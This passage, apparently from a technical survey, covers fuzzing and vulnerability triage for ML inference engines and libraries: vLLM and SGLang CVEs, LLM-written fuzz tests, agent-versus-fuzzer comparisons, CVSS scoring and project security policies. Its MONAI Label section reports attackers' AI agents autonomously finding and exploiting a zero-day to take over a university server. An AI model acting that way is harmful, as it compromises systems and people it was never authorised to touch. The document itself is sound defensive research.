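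They attribute the errors to cache data left over from other requests. The official record now disputes this. GCVE (2026) reproduces its 25 August version, which says the proposed patch did not fix the problem and quotes a third party with a harmless explanation. In that explanation, vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, and batches of different shapes can use different GPU code, which can round the results differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), last changed on 28 October, still lists the CVE as disputed.

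Some of the paper's evidence fits the rounding explanation better. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. If the victim had been reading another request's data, different data should usually have led to different errors. Rounding depends on the shape of the batch, so the other request's text wouldn't matter. The paper says in one place that a victim's wrong value, 63, was copied from another request, but 63 is the sum of 48 and 15, both from the victim's own problem.

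The baby-outfit answers also first differ at a harmless point, where the normal answer has "24 times 2" and the wrong one has "24 multiplied by 2". A model may well assign these almost equal probabilities, so rounding could swap them. The model then generates the rest of the answer from slightly different text, and a small change of wording can apparently be enough to make it get a number wrong.

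The stable answers alongside a normal request don't rule this out. If the normal request differed from the other kind in length or arrival time, the batch's shape would have differed too. The paper doesn't say whether the two kinds of request matched in length and timing.

An outsider did reproduce the changed answers. ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org, in *[Bugfix][V1] Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec to fix non-deterministic output*, a proposed fix from May 2026, replayed three of the fuzzer's traces. Two reproduced every expected difference (three of three and five of five), and in the third, 6 of 15 requests gave varying answers. The replays confirm that the answers change but do not establish the cause.

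The repair makes vLLM clear cache blocks before reusing them, which vLLM previously did only for one family of model designs. AjAnubolu had already proposed something similar, on the theory that a leftover NaN in an unused place could spread. vLLM gives unused places a weight of zero, which cancels any ordinary number left there, although zero times NaN is still NaN. But a NaN would probably ruin an answer completely, and the reported answers were fluent.

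The later proposal measured a throughput loss of roughly 2–5% in a patched copy but didn't report replaying the traces on it. If clearing the blocks leaves the differences in place, as the CVE record suggests, leftover data in those blocks is unlikely to be the cause. The record doesn't specify which patch failed or how anyone tested it.

Two checks would help identify the cause of the differences. One is to measure the log-probability gap at the first different token, which GRIEF's rule already uses but the paper doesn't report for these answers. The other is to replay the requests in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, gives the same output regardless of the size or order of the batch. Rounding is the likely cause if the differences disappear in this mode, and a fault in the cache becomes much more likely if they remain.

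A tester should first check that the mode works. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried an early version in *Batch-invariance*, and none of the small models they tested gave the same results in every batch. The tester should therefore pick a model from the list that vLLM has validated and use a supported GPU.

vLLM may well have had real faults of this kind in any case. parasol-aser, in *[Bugfix] Zero block_table row tail to fix concurrent variable-length prefill non-determinism*, describes a separate report of up to seven different answers to the same prompt in 20 runs. Batch-invariant mode made no difference. The proposed explanation is that vLLM keeps a table of the blocks each request uses and doesn't clear the end of a row when a shorter request takes it over. GPU code that reads too far along the row would then find another request's blocks. This repair was also still unmerged in June.

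On the published evidence, one client can change another's answers, but nobody has shown that one client's data leaks to another. Rounding explains the main examples at least as well as a cache fault does. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7141* nevertheless lists information disclosure as a possible result, and Brachfeld reports that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session in some cases. Brachfeld may be describing a different bug, because Zhao and colleagues say their replacement texts are evidence against direct leakage in this one.

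Users get a wrong answer either way. But if rounding is the cause, any mix of non-malicious requests could also trigger it, and the fix is to change a setting rather than issue a security patch.

### One client that stalled the others

The slowdown in vLLM is much better established. Eight clients sent ordinary requests while a ninth repeatedly sent one kind of valid but resource-intensive request, one at a time.

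| | Before | During (47 minutes) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim requests that got a first token | 3,618 | 16 | 3,552 |
| Median wait for it | 12.1 ms | 18.8 s | 12.2 ms |

The median understates the harm because it covers only the 16 requests that received any output. After those, the victims received nothing until the interference stopped. The two medians differ by a factor of about 1,550. The paper also reports a factor of 1,361 but doesn't explain which figures are being compared.

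When Zhao and colleagues traced an equivalent run, the GPU was idle between steps, whereas it would have been busy if the other requests were just queued behind a slow one. vLLM uses one loop on the CPU to start each step for every request in the batch. The slow request added work to that loop at every step, and the operating system kept pausing the loop to run something else, which stopped every user's request. Fairer scheduling inside vLLM wouldn't help by itself, because the scheduler can't make decisions while the loop isn't running.

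The usual protections would not have helped either. The server never crashed or reported an error, so a check that the process is alive would have passed. A limit on simultaneous requests wouldn't have stopped a client that sent one at a time, and a limit on requests per minute would probably have failed too, because each request did so much damage. The engine needs to limit the work that a single request can add to each step, or move that work out of the shared loop.

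This case is probably CVE-2026-9540. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) credits the same reporter as CVE-2026-7141, and the version and effect match this case. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) still listed the fix as awaiting acceptance.

### A crash after normal-looking logs

GRIEF found the third case, in SGLang, after about two minutes and fewer than 200 traces. The trace that exposed it contains 53 events, all valid, and crashes a freshly started server in about ten seconds.

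The engine's scheduler tracks which adapters are active, and its adapter manager tracks which ones are loaded. The fault occurs because these records can briefly differ under heavy load. Suppose the limit is eight and the manager has eight adapters loaded, but the scheduler counts seven. The scheduler then accepts a request for one more, and the batch needs nine. This fails an assertion in the manager, which stops the whole server.

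The assertion keeps the server from silently running a batch with the wrong adapter, but it ends every user's request because of one bad batch. A better fix would be to keep a single record of the loaded adapters, check each batch against that record just before running it, and requeue any request that doesn't fit.

The server keeps running for a while after the events that cause the disagreement before it crashes, so the last entries in its log are mostly successful requests from users who weren't involved. A developer with only the log would probably look in the wrong place. GRIEF's trace records the whole sequence of events and can be replayed.

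OSV's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026) describes a crash in the same component and version of SGLang, so it is very likely this bug. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), the fix was still waiting to be accepted on 9 July.

### What a small model and two engines leave untested

A small model is a sensible choice for fuzzing because the server can get through far more traces in eight hours. A fast GPU running a small model is also lightly loaded, so overload can't explain the failures. But a large model may use different GPU code and spread its work over several GPUs or machines, which must keep the state of each request consistent. A run on one GPU can't test that coordination. Zhao and colleagues also say that other engines, hardware and model designs may need extra code before GRIEF can test them.

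Later CVEs in vLLM suggest that many such faults remain outside the reach of any one tool:

- Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* concerns speculative decoding, in which the engine guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. A certain mix of requests could produce a token number that doesn't exist and crash the engine for every client.
- Red Hat's *Bug 2515383 (CVE-2026-73558)* (2026) records an integer overflow that leaked data between users. Unlike the evidence for CVE-2026-7141, this is described outright as a leak.
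- OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) describes an earlier repair that two parts of a prompt could bypass if vLLM loaded them at the same time. The repair switched on a safety check for the whole process and then restored the old setting. One part could therefore finish and switch the check off while the other was still loading. Version 0.26.0 fixed this.

A test that loads one prompt at a time would have missed the last of these, because the faulty repair fails only when two loads overlap. The use-after-free bugs in llama.cpp's web server came from the same kind of mistake, in which one thread undid something that another still relied on.

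Unlike GRIEF, which sends requests to a running server from outside, the open-source fuzzer *Fracture* saves a snapshot of the engine's internal state, alters it, runs the engine one step and checks rules that should always hold. This avoids waiting for the right timing to occur by chance. However, an altered snapshot may describe a state that no real sequence of requests could produce, much as fuzzing GPU functions without their usual CPU code raises false alarms. A tester should try to reproduce each finding with a trace of ordinary requests before reporting it. So far, *Fracture* supports only vLLM.

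### What operators and maintainers can do

The most reliable protection is to give customers who must not affect each other separate server processes, each with its own cache and scheduling loop. This uses more GPU memory, because each process loads its own copy of the model, so it may be practical only for the most sensitive customers. Allowing prefix sharing only within one customer's requests protects against some cache faults without loading extra copies of the model, but it does not prevent the slowdown or the crash.

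Operators should also limit the resources a single request can use by capping its length and switching off resource-intensive options their users don't need. For the slowdown, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* advises restricting network access to the server, which makes sense for an internal service but not for a public one.

Operators should monitor what users experience, for example by sending a short test request every few seconds and raising an alarm if the first token takes more than a second. Such an alarm would have gone off almost at once in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where 99% of normal requests received their first token within 27 ms. A test request with a known answer can also detect some corrupted answers, though harmless changes may occasionally appear unless the server runs in batch-invariant mode.

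To investigate a failure, the operator needs a record of when each request arrived, how long it was, which adapter it used and whether the client cancelled it. The record doesn't have to include the text of the requests. GRIEF found its bugs with made-up prompts, so a tester can often replace the original text with made-up text of the same length, as long as prompts that began with the same text still do.

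Maintainers can keep each confirmed trace as a regression test and replay it after every change to the scheduler or cache. Timing bugs need several replays because they may not appear every time. If a bug appears in 30% of replays, a single replay misses it 70% of the time, while ten replays all miss it only about 3% of the time ($0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$). Shifting the timings slightly between replays also helps, because a fix may prevent the bug at the original timings but not at timings a few milliseconds different.

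## Using language models to write tests and search for bugs

A language model can write the parts of a fuzzing set-up that take people the longest, such as test programs, harnesses and the rules for which inputs a function accepts. A conventional fuzzer then searches for bugs. Alternatively, an agent, which is a language model that can run commands and read the results, can do the search itself. It reads the code, identifies a possible fault, and writes and runs a test to check whether the fault is real. Most research on machine learning libraries so far has used the first approach.

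### Test programs written by a model

TitanFuzz (2023) uses one language model to write short programs that call a chosen library function. A second model then alters these programs by filling in parts that the tool has blanked out. Whole programs can trigger bugs that a single function call can't. For example, *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (Duan, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) cites a PyTorch function that lost a NaN on the GPU only when its input came directly from a logarithm.

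The programs also cause false alarms. TitanFuzz compares CPU and GPU results, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a test program may create its input with a random function, so the outputs differ even in a correct library. The tester can avoid this by creating the input once and giving both devices the same copy.

FuzzGPT, published in 2024, gives a language model programs that triggered past bugs so that the model writes more unusual programs. FuzzGPT randomly chooses which functions to test, and it also checks gradients. Its code is no longer available, so Duan, Mahmud and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison.

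Newer libraries have fewer old bug reports to learn from, so FUTURE (2025) fine-tunes models (trains them further on selected examples) to transfer bug-triggering code from established libraries to newer ones such as MindSpore and OneFlow. Zhang and colleagues object that FuzzGPT and FUTURE tend to copy the conditions that triggered old bugs without identifying why they caused a failure. They were promoting their own tool, which adapts a check along with the conditions, but the objection is reasonable. A tensor with more than $2^{31}$ elements may trigger a bug in one library but be harmless in another that counts elements differently.

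### Rules taken from documentation

VistaFuzz, the tool that Duan, Mahmud and colleagues built, uses a model only to read documentation. It works in four steps:

1. For each function, the model receives the documentation and the signature, which is the list of parameters that Python itself reports. It fills in a form for every parameter with the type, shape, permitted values and any link to another parameter.
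2. VistaFuzz checks the form against the signature. In three libraries, 9.8% of functions had a conflict, such as a parameter that the model had invented or left out. The signature overrides the model, and VistaFuzz drops functions whose conflicts it can't resolve.
3. An ordinary generator produces inputs that fit the form, including values near the limits of the number format.
4. VistaFuzz reports crashes, and NaNs or infinities that contradict the documentation.

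The form allows three kinds of link. One parameter can copy another's shape, copy its data type, or name one of its dimensions. If `x` has shape (3, 5), for example, a second tensor that must match it also gets shape (3, 5), and a parameter that selects a dimension must be 0, 1 or a negative equivalent. When the researchers switched these links off, the validity ratio for PyTorch functions that had them fell from 96.1% to 43.4%. A solver can handle more complicated rules, but these three kinds covered 90% of the links that people found in a sample of 180 functions.

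VistaFuzz tested 7,718 functions in 12 libraries and flagged 121 cases. The researchers discarded 47 by hand and reported the other 74. Developers have confirmed 47 of the reports and fixed 38 of those. Another 16 are pending, and 11 were duplicates, expected behaviour or otherwise not separate bugs. There are fewer different mistakes than reports, because the 74 reports fall into 48 groups, one of which contains 17 reports.

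That largest group is a good example of a bug that a crash check would miss. SciPy's `i0` function computes a modified Bessel function, which for large $x$ is close to

$$\frac{e^x}{\sqrt{2\pi x}}.$$

At $x = 713$, $e^x$ is about $4.5 \times 10^{309}$, but the largest 64-bit floating-point number is about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, so the result becomes infinity before it is divided by about 67. The correct answer, $6.7 \times 10^{307}$, is within range. One repair is to calculate $e^{x/2}$, divide it by 67 and then multiply by $e^{x/2}$ again.

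Six other libraries, including NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow, had the same fault. Comparing the libraries' outputs would probably not have exposed it, since they would all have returned infinity.

### How the tools compare

To compare tools fairly, Duan, Mahmud and colleagues collected 27 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow that other people had reported. Each tool had 60 seconds per function and five attempts, and all used the same checks.

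| Tool | Source of its inputs | Crashes (of 16) | NaN or infinity (of 11) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VistaFuzz | Documentation, read by a model | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| TitanFuzz | Programs written by a model | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| ACETest | Source code | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| DocTer | Documentation, read by learned rules | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| FreeFuzz | Existing code that calls the library | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| VistaFuzz's model, used directly | Input generators written by the model | 2 | 1 | 3 |

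In the last row, the same model received the same documentation but had to write code that generated the inputs, and it found a quarter as many bugs as VistaFuzz. This is good evidence that the form and the ordinary generator account for much of VistaFuzz's success. However, the model was a fairly small one from 2024, and a current one might do much better on its own.

VistaFuzz tied with TitanFuzz, but the comparison probably favored VistaFuzz. Every bug in the set can be triggered with one function call, which removes the main advantage of writing whole programs, as TitanFuzz does. TitanFuzz also ran on its old released seed programs, except those that no longer worked with the current libraries.

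On MindSpore and OneFlow, VistaFuzz found nine issues and FUTURE found three, but VistaFuzz could test 1,380 functions to FUTURE's 300, and seven of its nine issues are still pending. On the functions that both could test, VistaFuzz reached about 11–12% more lines of code.

VistaFuzz and TitanFuzz differ more clearly in how much computing time they need. VistaFuzz runs its model once per function, which took 23 hours for all 7,718 functions on the researchers' workstation. Fuzzing the functions one after another, for 60 seconds each, takes another 129 hours. TitanFuzz needs a model for every program it generates, so the time spent running the model grows with the length of the run.

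VistaFuzz is designed to test functions within their documented rules, so it doesn't find bugs caused by missing input checks. It also skipped 512 functions because they lacked usable documentation or a signature. Those functions may be worth testing some other way, because in an earlier study of OpenCV, poorly documented functions were 9.7% of those tested but accounted for 29.4% of the bugs found.

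### Harnesses and properties

Models can also write harnesses for code that people have already fuzzed. Google (2024) used such a harness to find a vulnerability that had probably existed for two decades and that the existing human-written harnesses could not have reached. In cJSON, a library that reads JSON, a model-written harness exposed a new vulnerability in a function that already had a harness. The old harness could run every line and still miss the bug, because the same lines can behave differently under other settings. A maintainer with a working harness may therefore benefit from a second one that sets the program up differently.

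Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used an agent that reads a Python package and infers properties that should always hold, much like the relations in metamorphic testing. It then writes tests for these properties and runs them on many generated inputs. Anthropic says the agent found hundreds of potential bugs in packages such as NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and that people carefully reviewed each one before reporting it.

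### The MONAI Label attack

The best-documented case of agents finding a flaw in machine learning software on their own is an attack through MONAI Label, an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train models on them. According to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), Amazon's threat intelligence team reported in November that attackers' agents had found an unknown flaw in the server and used it against a university. Amazon reconstructed the attack from records the attackers had left on the internet without a password. The operator chose the targets and the goal but let the agents choose the methods.

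The flaw let anyone who could reach the server write files outside its storage folder without logging in. In a later session, the agents used it to gain full control of one university server. Amazon suspects that the attackers broke into a second university in the same way but hasn't confirmed it. The flaw's CVE record, CVE-2026-133968, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

In their best attempt, the agents took about 11 minutes to get from mapping the server's interface to writing files, but they were not usually that fast. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes another attempt that took 148 actions over 16 hours and failed.

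Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was new because it found no earlier fix, advisory, issue or database entry for it, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). This is strong evidence that nobody had published the flaw, though someone could have known about it privately.

The maintainers merged a fix on 19 October that makes the server keep every upload inside the approved folders. By 21 November they hadn't released a version with the fix, and the newest package dated from 2024. Three days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the US government had told its agencies to patch the flaw. Until a fixed package is available, an operator can build the server from the repaired source, turn on the login and block access from untrusted networks.

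An ordinary fuzzer would probably have missed this flaw even if it had sent the right request, because the server wrote the file successfully and didn't crash. A steered check would make the failure visible:

```
when the server opens a file for writing:
    if the file's real location is outside the storage folder:
        crash
```

The check is short and raises few false alarms if the tester also allows the server's log and temporary folders. Someone has to think of the rule before writing the check, and agents seem to have an advantage at thinking of such rules.

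### Four ways to look for logic bugs

A logic bug breaks an invariant, a rule the program should follow, usually without causing a crash. A software fault that makes a model predict wrongly usually doesn't cause a crash either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs and concludes that the simplest worked best.

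In agentic code review, the model reads the code and tests whether possible bugs are real. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show step by step that the code is correct and looks for a step that fails. A third method uses the model to help set up a fuzzer. A fourth uses it to drive symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to find values that lead to a chosen point in the program.

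*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test, which used 21 known bugs: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the PNG decoder image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd (three) and Brotli (one). The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unpatched source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The patched version was the oracle, so the model had found the bug if an input gave a different output or return value in the two versions. Each method had three runs per bug, and the bug counted as found if any run succeeded.

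| Method | Model had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

With the rule supplied, the model suspected 13 of the bugs while reading code for symbolic execution, but the engine confirmed only two.

Knowing the rule roughly doubled the success of the two best methods. Maintainers can apply this without a new tool by writing down what each function should guarantee. The difference between 11 and 8 is too small to show that review beats informal proof.

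Fuzzing did badly even when the model knew the rule. To find a logic bug by fuzzing, the model has to turn the rule into a check that the fuzzer can run, and the fuzzer then has to reach a rare input. A failure at either step means a score of zero. The result is discouraging for steered fuzzing of logic bugs in general, but it depends on the quality of the checks and how long the fuzzer ran. It is also weak evidence about memory bugs, where a sanitizer already supplies the check.

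The patched version works well as an oracle because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But a run with one correct input and 999 useless ones still counts as a success, so the scores don't measure false reports. The researchers also assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the bug. A model might have memorised some of these bugs from its training data. They tested for this by asking about the bugs without showing the source code, but a model that fails this test might still recognise the code.

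The comparison method can't be applied directly to a new bug, because nobody has written the patch yet. An agent can propose a patch and show that it changes the output, but this doesn't show which output is correct. A person still has to decide that, or the tester needs one of the independent checks used for bugs that produce wrong numbers, such as a second implementation.

Language models are improving quickly at this task. In code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the result, but the oracle leaves little room to score them generously.

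### Agents against fuzzers on the same code

The fairest comparison of the two approaches comes from Google, which runs both on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. V8 isn't machine learning software, and people have fuzzed it for years, so few easy bugs remain for a new tool to find. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the fuzzer Fuzzilli with the agent BigSleep from April through September 2026.

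| | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Of those, reports that led to a fix | 37 | 45 |

The last row also excludes duplicates and intended behaviour, and Groß calls the result roughly a tie. By the middle row's count, the fuzzer would have looked almost twice as good as the agent, partly because that count includes duplicate reports of the same bug. About 21% of the fuzzer's vulnerability reports led to a fix, compared with 47% of the agent's. Most of the other reports weren't necessarily false alarms, but a person or a program still had to sort them.

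The two tools often found different bugs. The overlap was 25% in bug-tracker records, while separate experiments suggested about 60%. The records probably understate the overlap, because once a bug reported by one tool is fixed, the other can't find it. Even at 60% overlap, either tool alone would miss a substantial share of the vulnerabilities.

Cost is harder to compare. Groß gives no cost per bug because nobody has tuned either system to keep it low. In *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, the database company Materialize reports that a newer model found no more bugs than its predecessor but raised fewer false alarms, because it read more of the surrounding code to check that each bug could really happen, which used far more tokens. Materialize also ran into safeguards that block requests to look for vulnerabilities, and developers may have to apply for an exemption to test their own software.

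A fuzzer's search is easier to repeat than an agent's, because a tester can save the seeds, settings and program version and run much the same search again later. An agent may take a different route each time, and the company that hosts its model may change or withdraw the model. VistaFuzz avoids these problems by running an open model locally with randomness turned off. But once an agent has produced an input that triggers a bug, the bug is as easy to reproduce as one found by a fuzzer.

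When a fuzzer finds nothing, it still leaves a count of runs and a coverage report, which can show that it never reached the parser. An agent that reports no bugs may have checked the code thoroughly or misunderstood it, and its written explanation is weaker evidence than the fuzzer's measurements.

Agents can use information that fuzzers ignore. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes how Claude looked for a flaw in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF documents. Fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing, so Claude examined the history of changes to the code. The same approach would suit llama.cpp's GGUF loader, which has had a series of incomplete fixes. Fuzzers do better when a bug depends on an unremarkable number, such as 713 for `i0`, which few people or models would think to try after reading the documentation.

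Agents may also find more serious bugs, but the evidence is weaker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing both how fast people find vulnerabilities and which types they find. Its main figure, as given in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), is that half of AI-discovered vulnerabilities lead to remote code execution. The figure doesn't come from comparing tools on the same code, so it may reflect people pointing AI at the most exposed software or reporting only the worst of what it finds.

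### Combining the two

The strongest results so far come from giving each part of the work to the tool that is better at it. In Code-Augur, for example, a model writes assertions and a fuzzer tries to break them, with inputs that come closer to breaking an assertion also counted as progress. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports that Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading agent systems on two sets of known vulnerabilities. The wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the software and on the system chosen for comparison.

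A maintainer of a machine learning library could first have a model write several harnesses, then check a coverage report to confirm that they reach the intended code. The fuzzer should run with sanitizers for as long as it keeps reaching new code. After each crash, an agent can search for similar code and write a test for every suspicious place. Agents should also review code that can fail without crashing, such as code that handles logins, file locations or one user's data on a shared server.

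However a bug was found, the final test should be a script that reproduces the failure in the released version without the model's help. Running the script also catches results that an agent reported but never obtained.

For small, critical components, a formal proof may eventually replace part of this testing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Unlike a fuzzing session, a proof covers every possible input, but only for the property being proved. For example, an image decoder proved never to write outside its buffer could still draw only half of an image.

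## Deciding which failures are vulnerabilities

A fuzzing session can produce thousands of crashing inputs, but very few turn out to be separate vulnerabilities. A bug is a vulnerability only if it lets someone do something they couldn't already do. The tester therefore has to work out how many bugs caused the crashes, who can trigger each one and what that person gains.

### From crashing inputs to separate bugs

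A sensible order of work is:

1. Reproduce the failure. Run the saved input several times on a clean build of the released version, and note the settings and hardware. If the fuzzer called an internal function directly, repeat the failure through the public interface, as Christou and colleagues did with IvySyn.
2. Reduce the input. Delete parts of it for as long as the program still fails in the same place. A reducer that accepts any crash can drift from one bug to another.
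3. Group the failures by cause. Start with the stack trace, which lists the chain of function calls that led to the crash.
4. Find the fault. Work backwards from the crash to the first wrong value. A program may crash while copying pixels because of a multiplication it did much earlier.
5. Establish whether an outsider can supply the value that causes the failure.
6. Rate the effect.

Stack traces give only a first guess at the groups, because one fault can crash a program in several places and two faults can crash it in the same place. Suppose a fuzzer saves 3,000 files that crash an image decoder. The decoder calculates the size of its buffer with an unchecked multiplication, and it also trusts colour numbers that may lie outside the palette. The tester repairs one fault at a time and reruns every file:

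| Where the decoder crashed | Files | Still crash after the size repair | Still crash after both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a grey row | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying a colour row | 760 | 0 | 0 |
| Making a thumbnail | 290 | 12 | 0 |
| Looking up a colour | 50 | 50 | 0 |

All 3,000 files come from two bugs. Grouping them by location would have produced four groups, and AFL's rule, which separates different paths through the code, could have produced hundreds. The 12 thumbnail files belong with the palette bug, which would not have been clear from the location alone.

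Each repair should be as narrow as possible. If the tester stopped the overflow by rejecting every image wider than 100 pixels, many files with a bad colour number would stop crashing too, and the two bugs would look like one.

Official vulnerability counts also depend on how bugs are grouped. TensorFlow published 15 separate security advisories for divisions by zero that release 2.5.0 fixed in TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and other small devices. One team reported all 15. But a single advisory from 2022 covers integer overflows in most of one family of operators.

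### The same fault with and without an attacker

CVE-2023-25667 is a useful example of a fault that an outsider can reach. TensorFlow multiplied the number of frames in a GIF by their height, width and number of colour channels, and the result could overflow a 32-bit number. According to stack.watch, a site that tracks CVEs, a Full HD screen recording needs only 346 frames:

$$346 \times 1080 \times 1920 \times 3 = 2{,}152{,}396{,}800 > 2^{31}.$$

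The repair is to multiply in 64 bits and reject totals above a limit.

Suppose two programs contain this fault, with the same faulty line and the same crash. In one, the programmer's own Python code passes the frame count, so the program crashes only if the programmer asks for an absurd number of frames. In the other, a server reads the count from a GIF that a stranger uploads.

CVSS version 3.1 scores a flaw by adding its impact to how easy it is to exploit, then rounding up to one decimal place. If the effects stay inside the vulnerable program, exploitability is

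$$8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U.$$

$V$ is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.55 for a local one. $C$ is 0.77 if the attack needs no special conditions. $P$ is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 if the attacker needs an ordinary account. $U$ is 0.85 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 otherwise. A complete crash with no other harm has an impact of $6.42 \times 0.56 = 3.60$.

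| Who triggers the crash | Exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with an account on the machine | 1.83 | 5.5 |
| Someone who persuades the victim to open a file | 1.83 | 5.5 |
| A logged-in customer who uploads a file | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Anyone who uploads a file | 3.89 | 7.5 |

The uploaded GIF scores 7.5. If it also let the attacker run code, the impact would rise to 5.87 and the score to 9.8.

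The programmer's own mistake is not a vulnerability, because somebody who can already run Python as that user can stop the program without the bug. A reporter might score it as a local attack and get 5.5, which is too high. CVSS is built on the assumption that an attacker exists, so it has no setting for this case. The tester has to determine which failures an attacker can reach before scoring, and score only those.

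Published scores often don't reflect this step. CVE-2023-25660 is a crash in TensorFlow's `Print` operator when the caller sets one argument to zero. *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, another list of CVEs, rates it 7.5 and the GIF bug 6.5, so a bug that normally depends on an argument the programmer sets ranks above one in an image decoder. Stack.watch rates both 7.5. The two lists also disagree on CVE-2022-41910, rating it 4.8 and 9.1 and attributing it to different functions.

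A single setting can account for such differences. ManageEngine's *CVE-2022-23594* and *CVE-2022-23586* both concern altered model files that crash Python, but the first scores 5.5 as a local attack and the second 6.5 as a network attack. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30979* (2026) also gives 5.5 to a crash in llama.cpp, as a local attack that requires some action by the victim. Comparing scores requires reading these settings as well as the total.

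Some bugs fall between the two programs in the example. CVE-2023-25661 let an invalid input crash a model with an ordinary `Convolution3DTranspose` layer. Whether a stranger can get such an input to the model depends on how the operator's program prepares requests. A fixed resizing step might block it, while a service that accepts raw tensors might let it through.

CVSS handles silent failures less well. A rater can score a wrong answer as a loss of integrity, but only as "low" or "high", which give 5.3 and 7.5 for an attack by anyone on the network. The same bug could cause software to miss a face in a holiday album or at a border gate, so the rater has to know what the operator does with the answer.

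### What TensorFlow counts as a vulnerability

Under an earlier version of TensorFlow's security policy, any bug that made TensorFlow read or write memory it didn't own, or exit uncleanly, was a vulnerability. So most crashes from an operator fuzzer qualified.

TensorFlow's current policy recognises a vulnerability only if it arises in a use that the policy describes as safe. Both the current and earlier versions treat a model as a program, because a model can contain operations that read and write files. The current version goes further and treats running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. Memory corruption in an operator therefore counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a "production-grade, benign" model, and the reporter must demonstrate the exploit against a model published by Google's parent company.

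The policy also lists input formats that count as safe for untrusted data, including PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV and CSV. The GIF overflow would therefore still qualify as a vulnerability, but a similar bug in the JPEG decoder would not, because JPEG isn't on the list. Many services nevertheless accept JPEG photographs from strangers. Under the policy, it also isn't a vulnerability if one model brings down a server it shares with other models.

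The requirement to use a published Google model is hard to defend. It gives maintainers a clear test, but a company's private model can be just as benign and may use operators that no published Google model contains.

### PyTorch, llama.cpp and vLLM

| Project | Malicious model | Denial of service | Traffic between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 2.6.0 | Excluded, though one loading option is described as secure | No general rule | Internal networks only |
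| llama.cpp, early 2026 | Unclear | Excluded for the web server | Warns against the RPC server on untrusted networks |
| vLLM | Refers to PyTorch's policy | Moderate severity | Needs an isolated network |

PyTorch's *Security Policy* also describes models as programs, but it says that loading a file with the option `weights_only=True` is secure as far as the developers know. OSV's *PyTorch* describes a flaw that allowed code execution despite this option. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes a later-stage failure of the same protection, in which a malicious file could corrupt memory. Both flaws are clearly vulnerabilities, because users who followed the policy's advice were still exposed.

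llama.cpp's *Security Policy* is harder to apply. It covers the folders with the GGUF code but also says that nothing under its heading on untrusted models counts as a vulnerability. ngxson (2026), in *security*, had narrowed the policy's scope that January. Two of the GGUF overflows nevertheless received CVEs in March, so the exclusion did not keep such bugs out of the public record.

The policy is also inconsistent about the web server. ngxson wrote in the discussion that the security programme should cover only servers on public networks, yet the policy tells users not to expose the server to an untrusted network. The policy excludes denial of service whether or not the server is on a public network, and it requires a working proof of concept for every report.

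vLLM's *Security Policy* is more generous to reporters of crashes. It puts denial of service in its moderate class, which corresponds to CVSS scores from 4.0 to 6.9. A crash that any client can cause scores 7.5 by the standard formula, so this class understates it. For a server with many users, vLLM's treatment is still better than llama.cpp's blanket exclusion, because one client can cut off all the others.

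vLLM's documentation rules out some uses too. vLLM warns operators not to let untrusted clients load adapters while the server is running. Such a warning only protects people if the software lets them follow it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a service that operators were supposed to confine to a private network by setting its address. A PyTorch default exposed it more widely. That is a vulnerability even under a narrow policy, because the operator had done what the documentation asked.

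### Are such limits reasonable?

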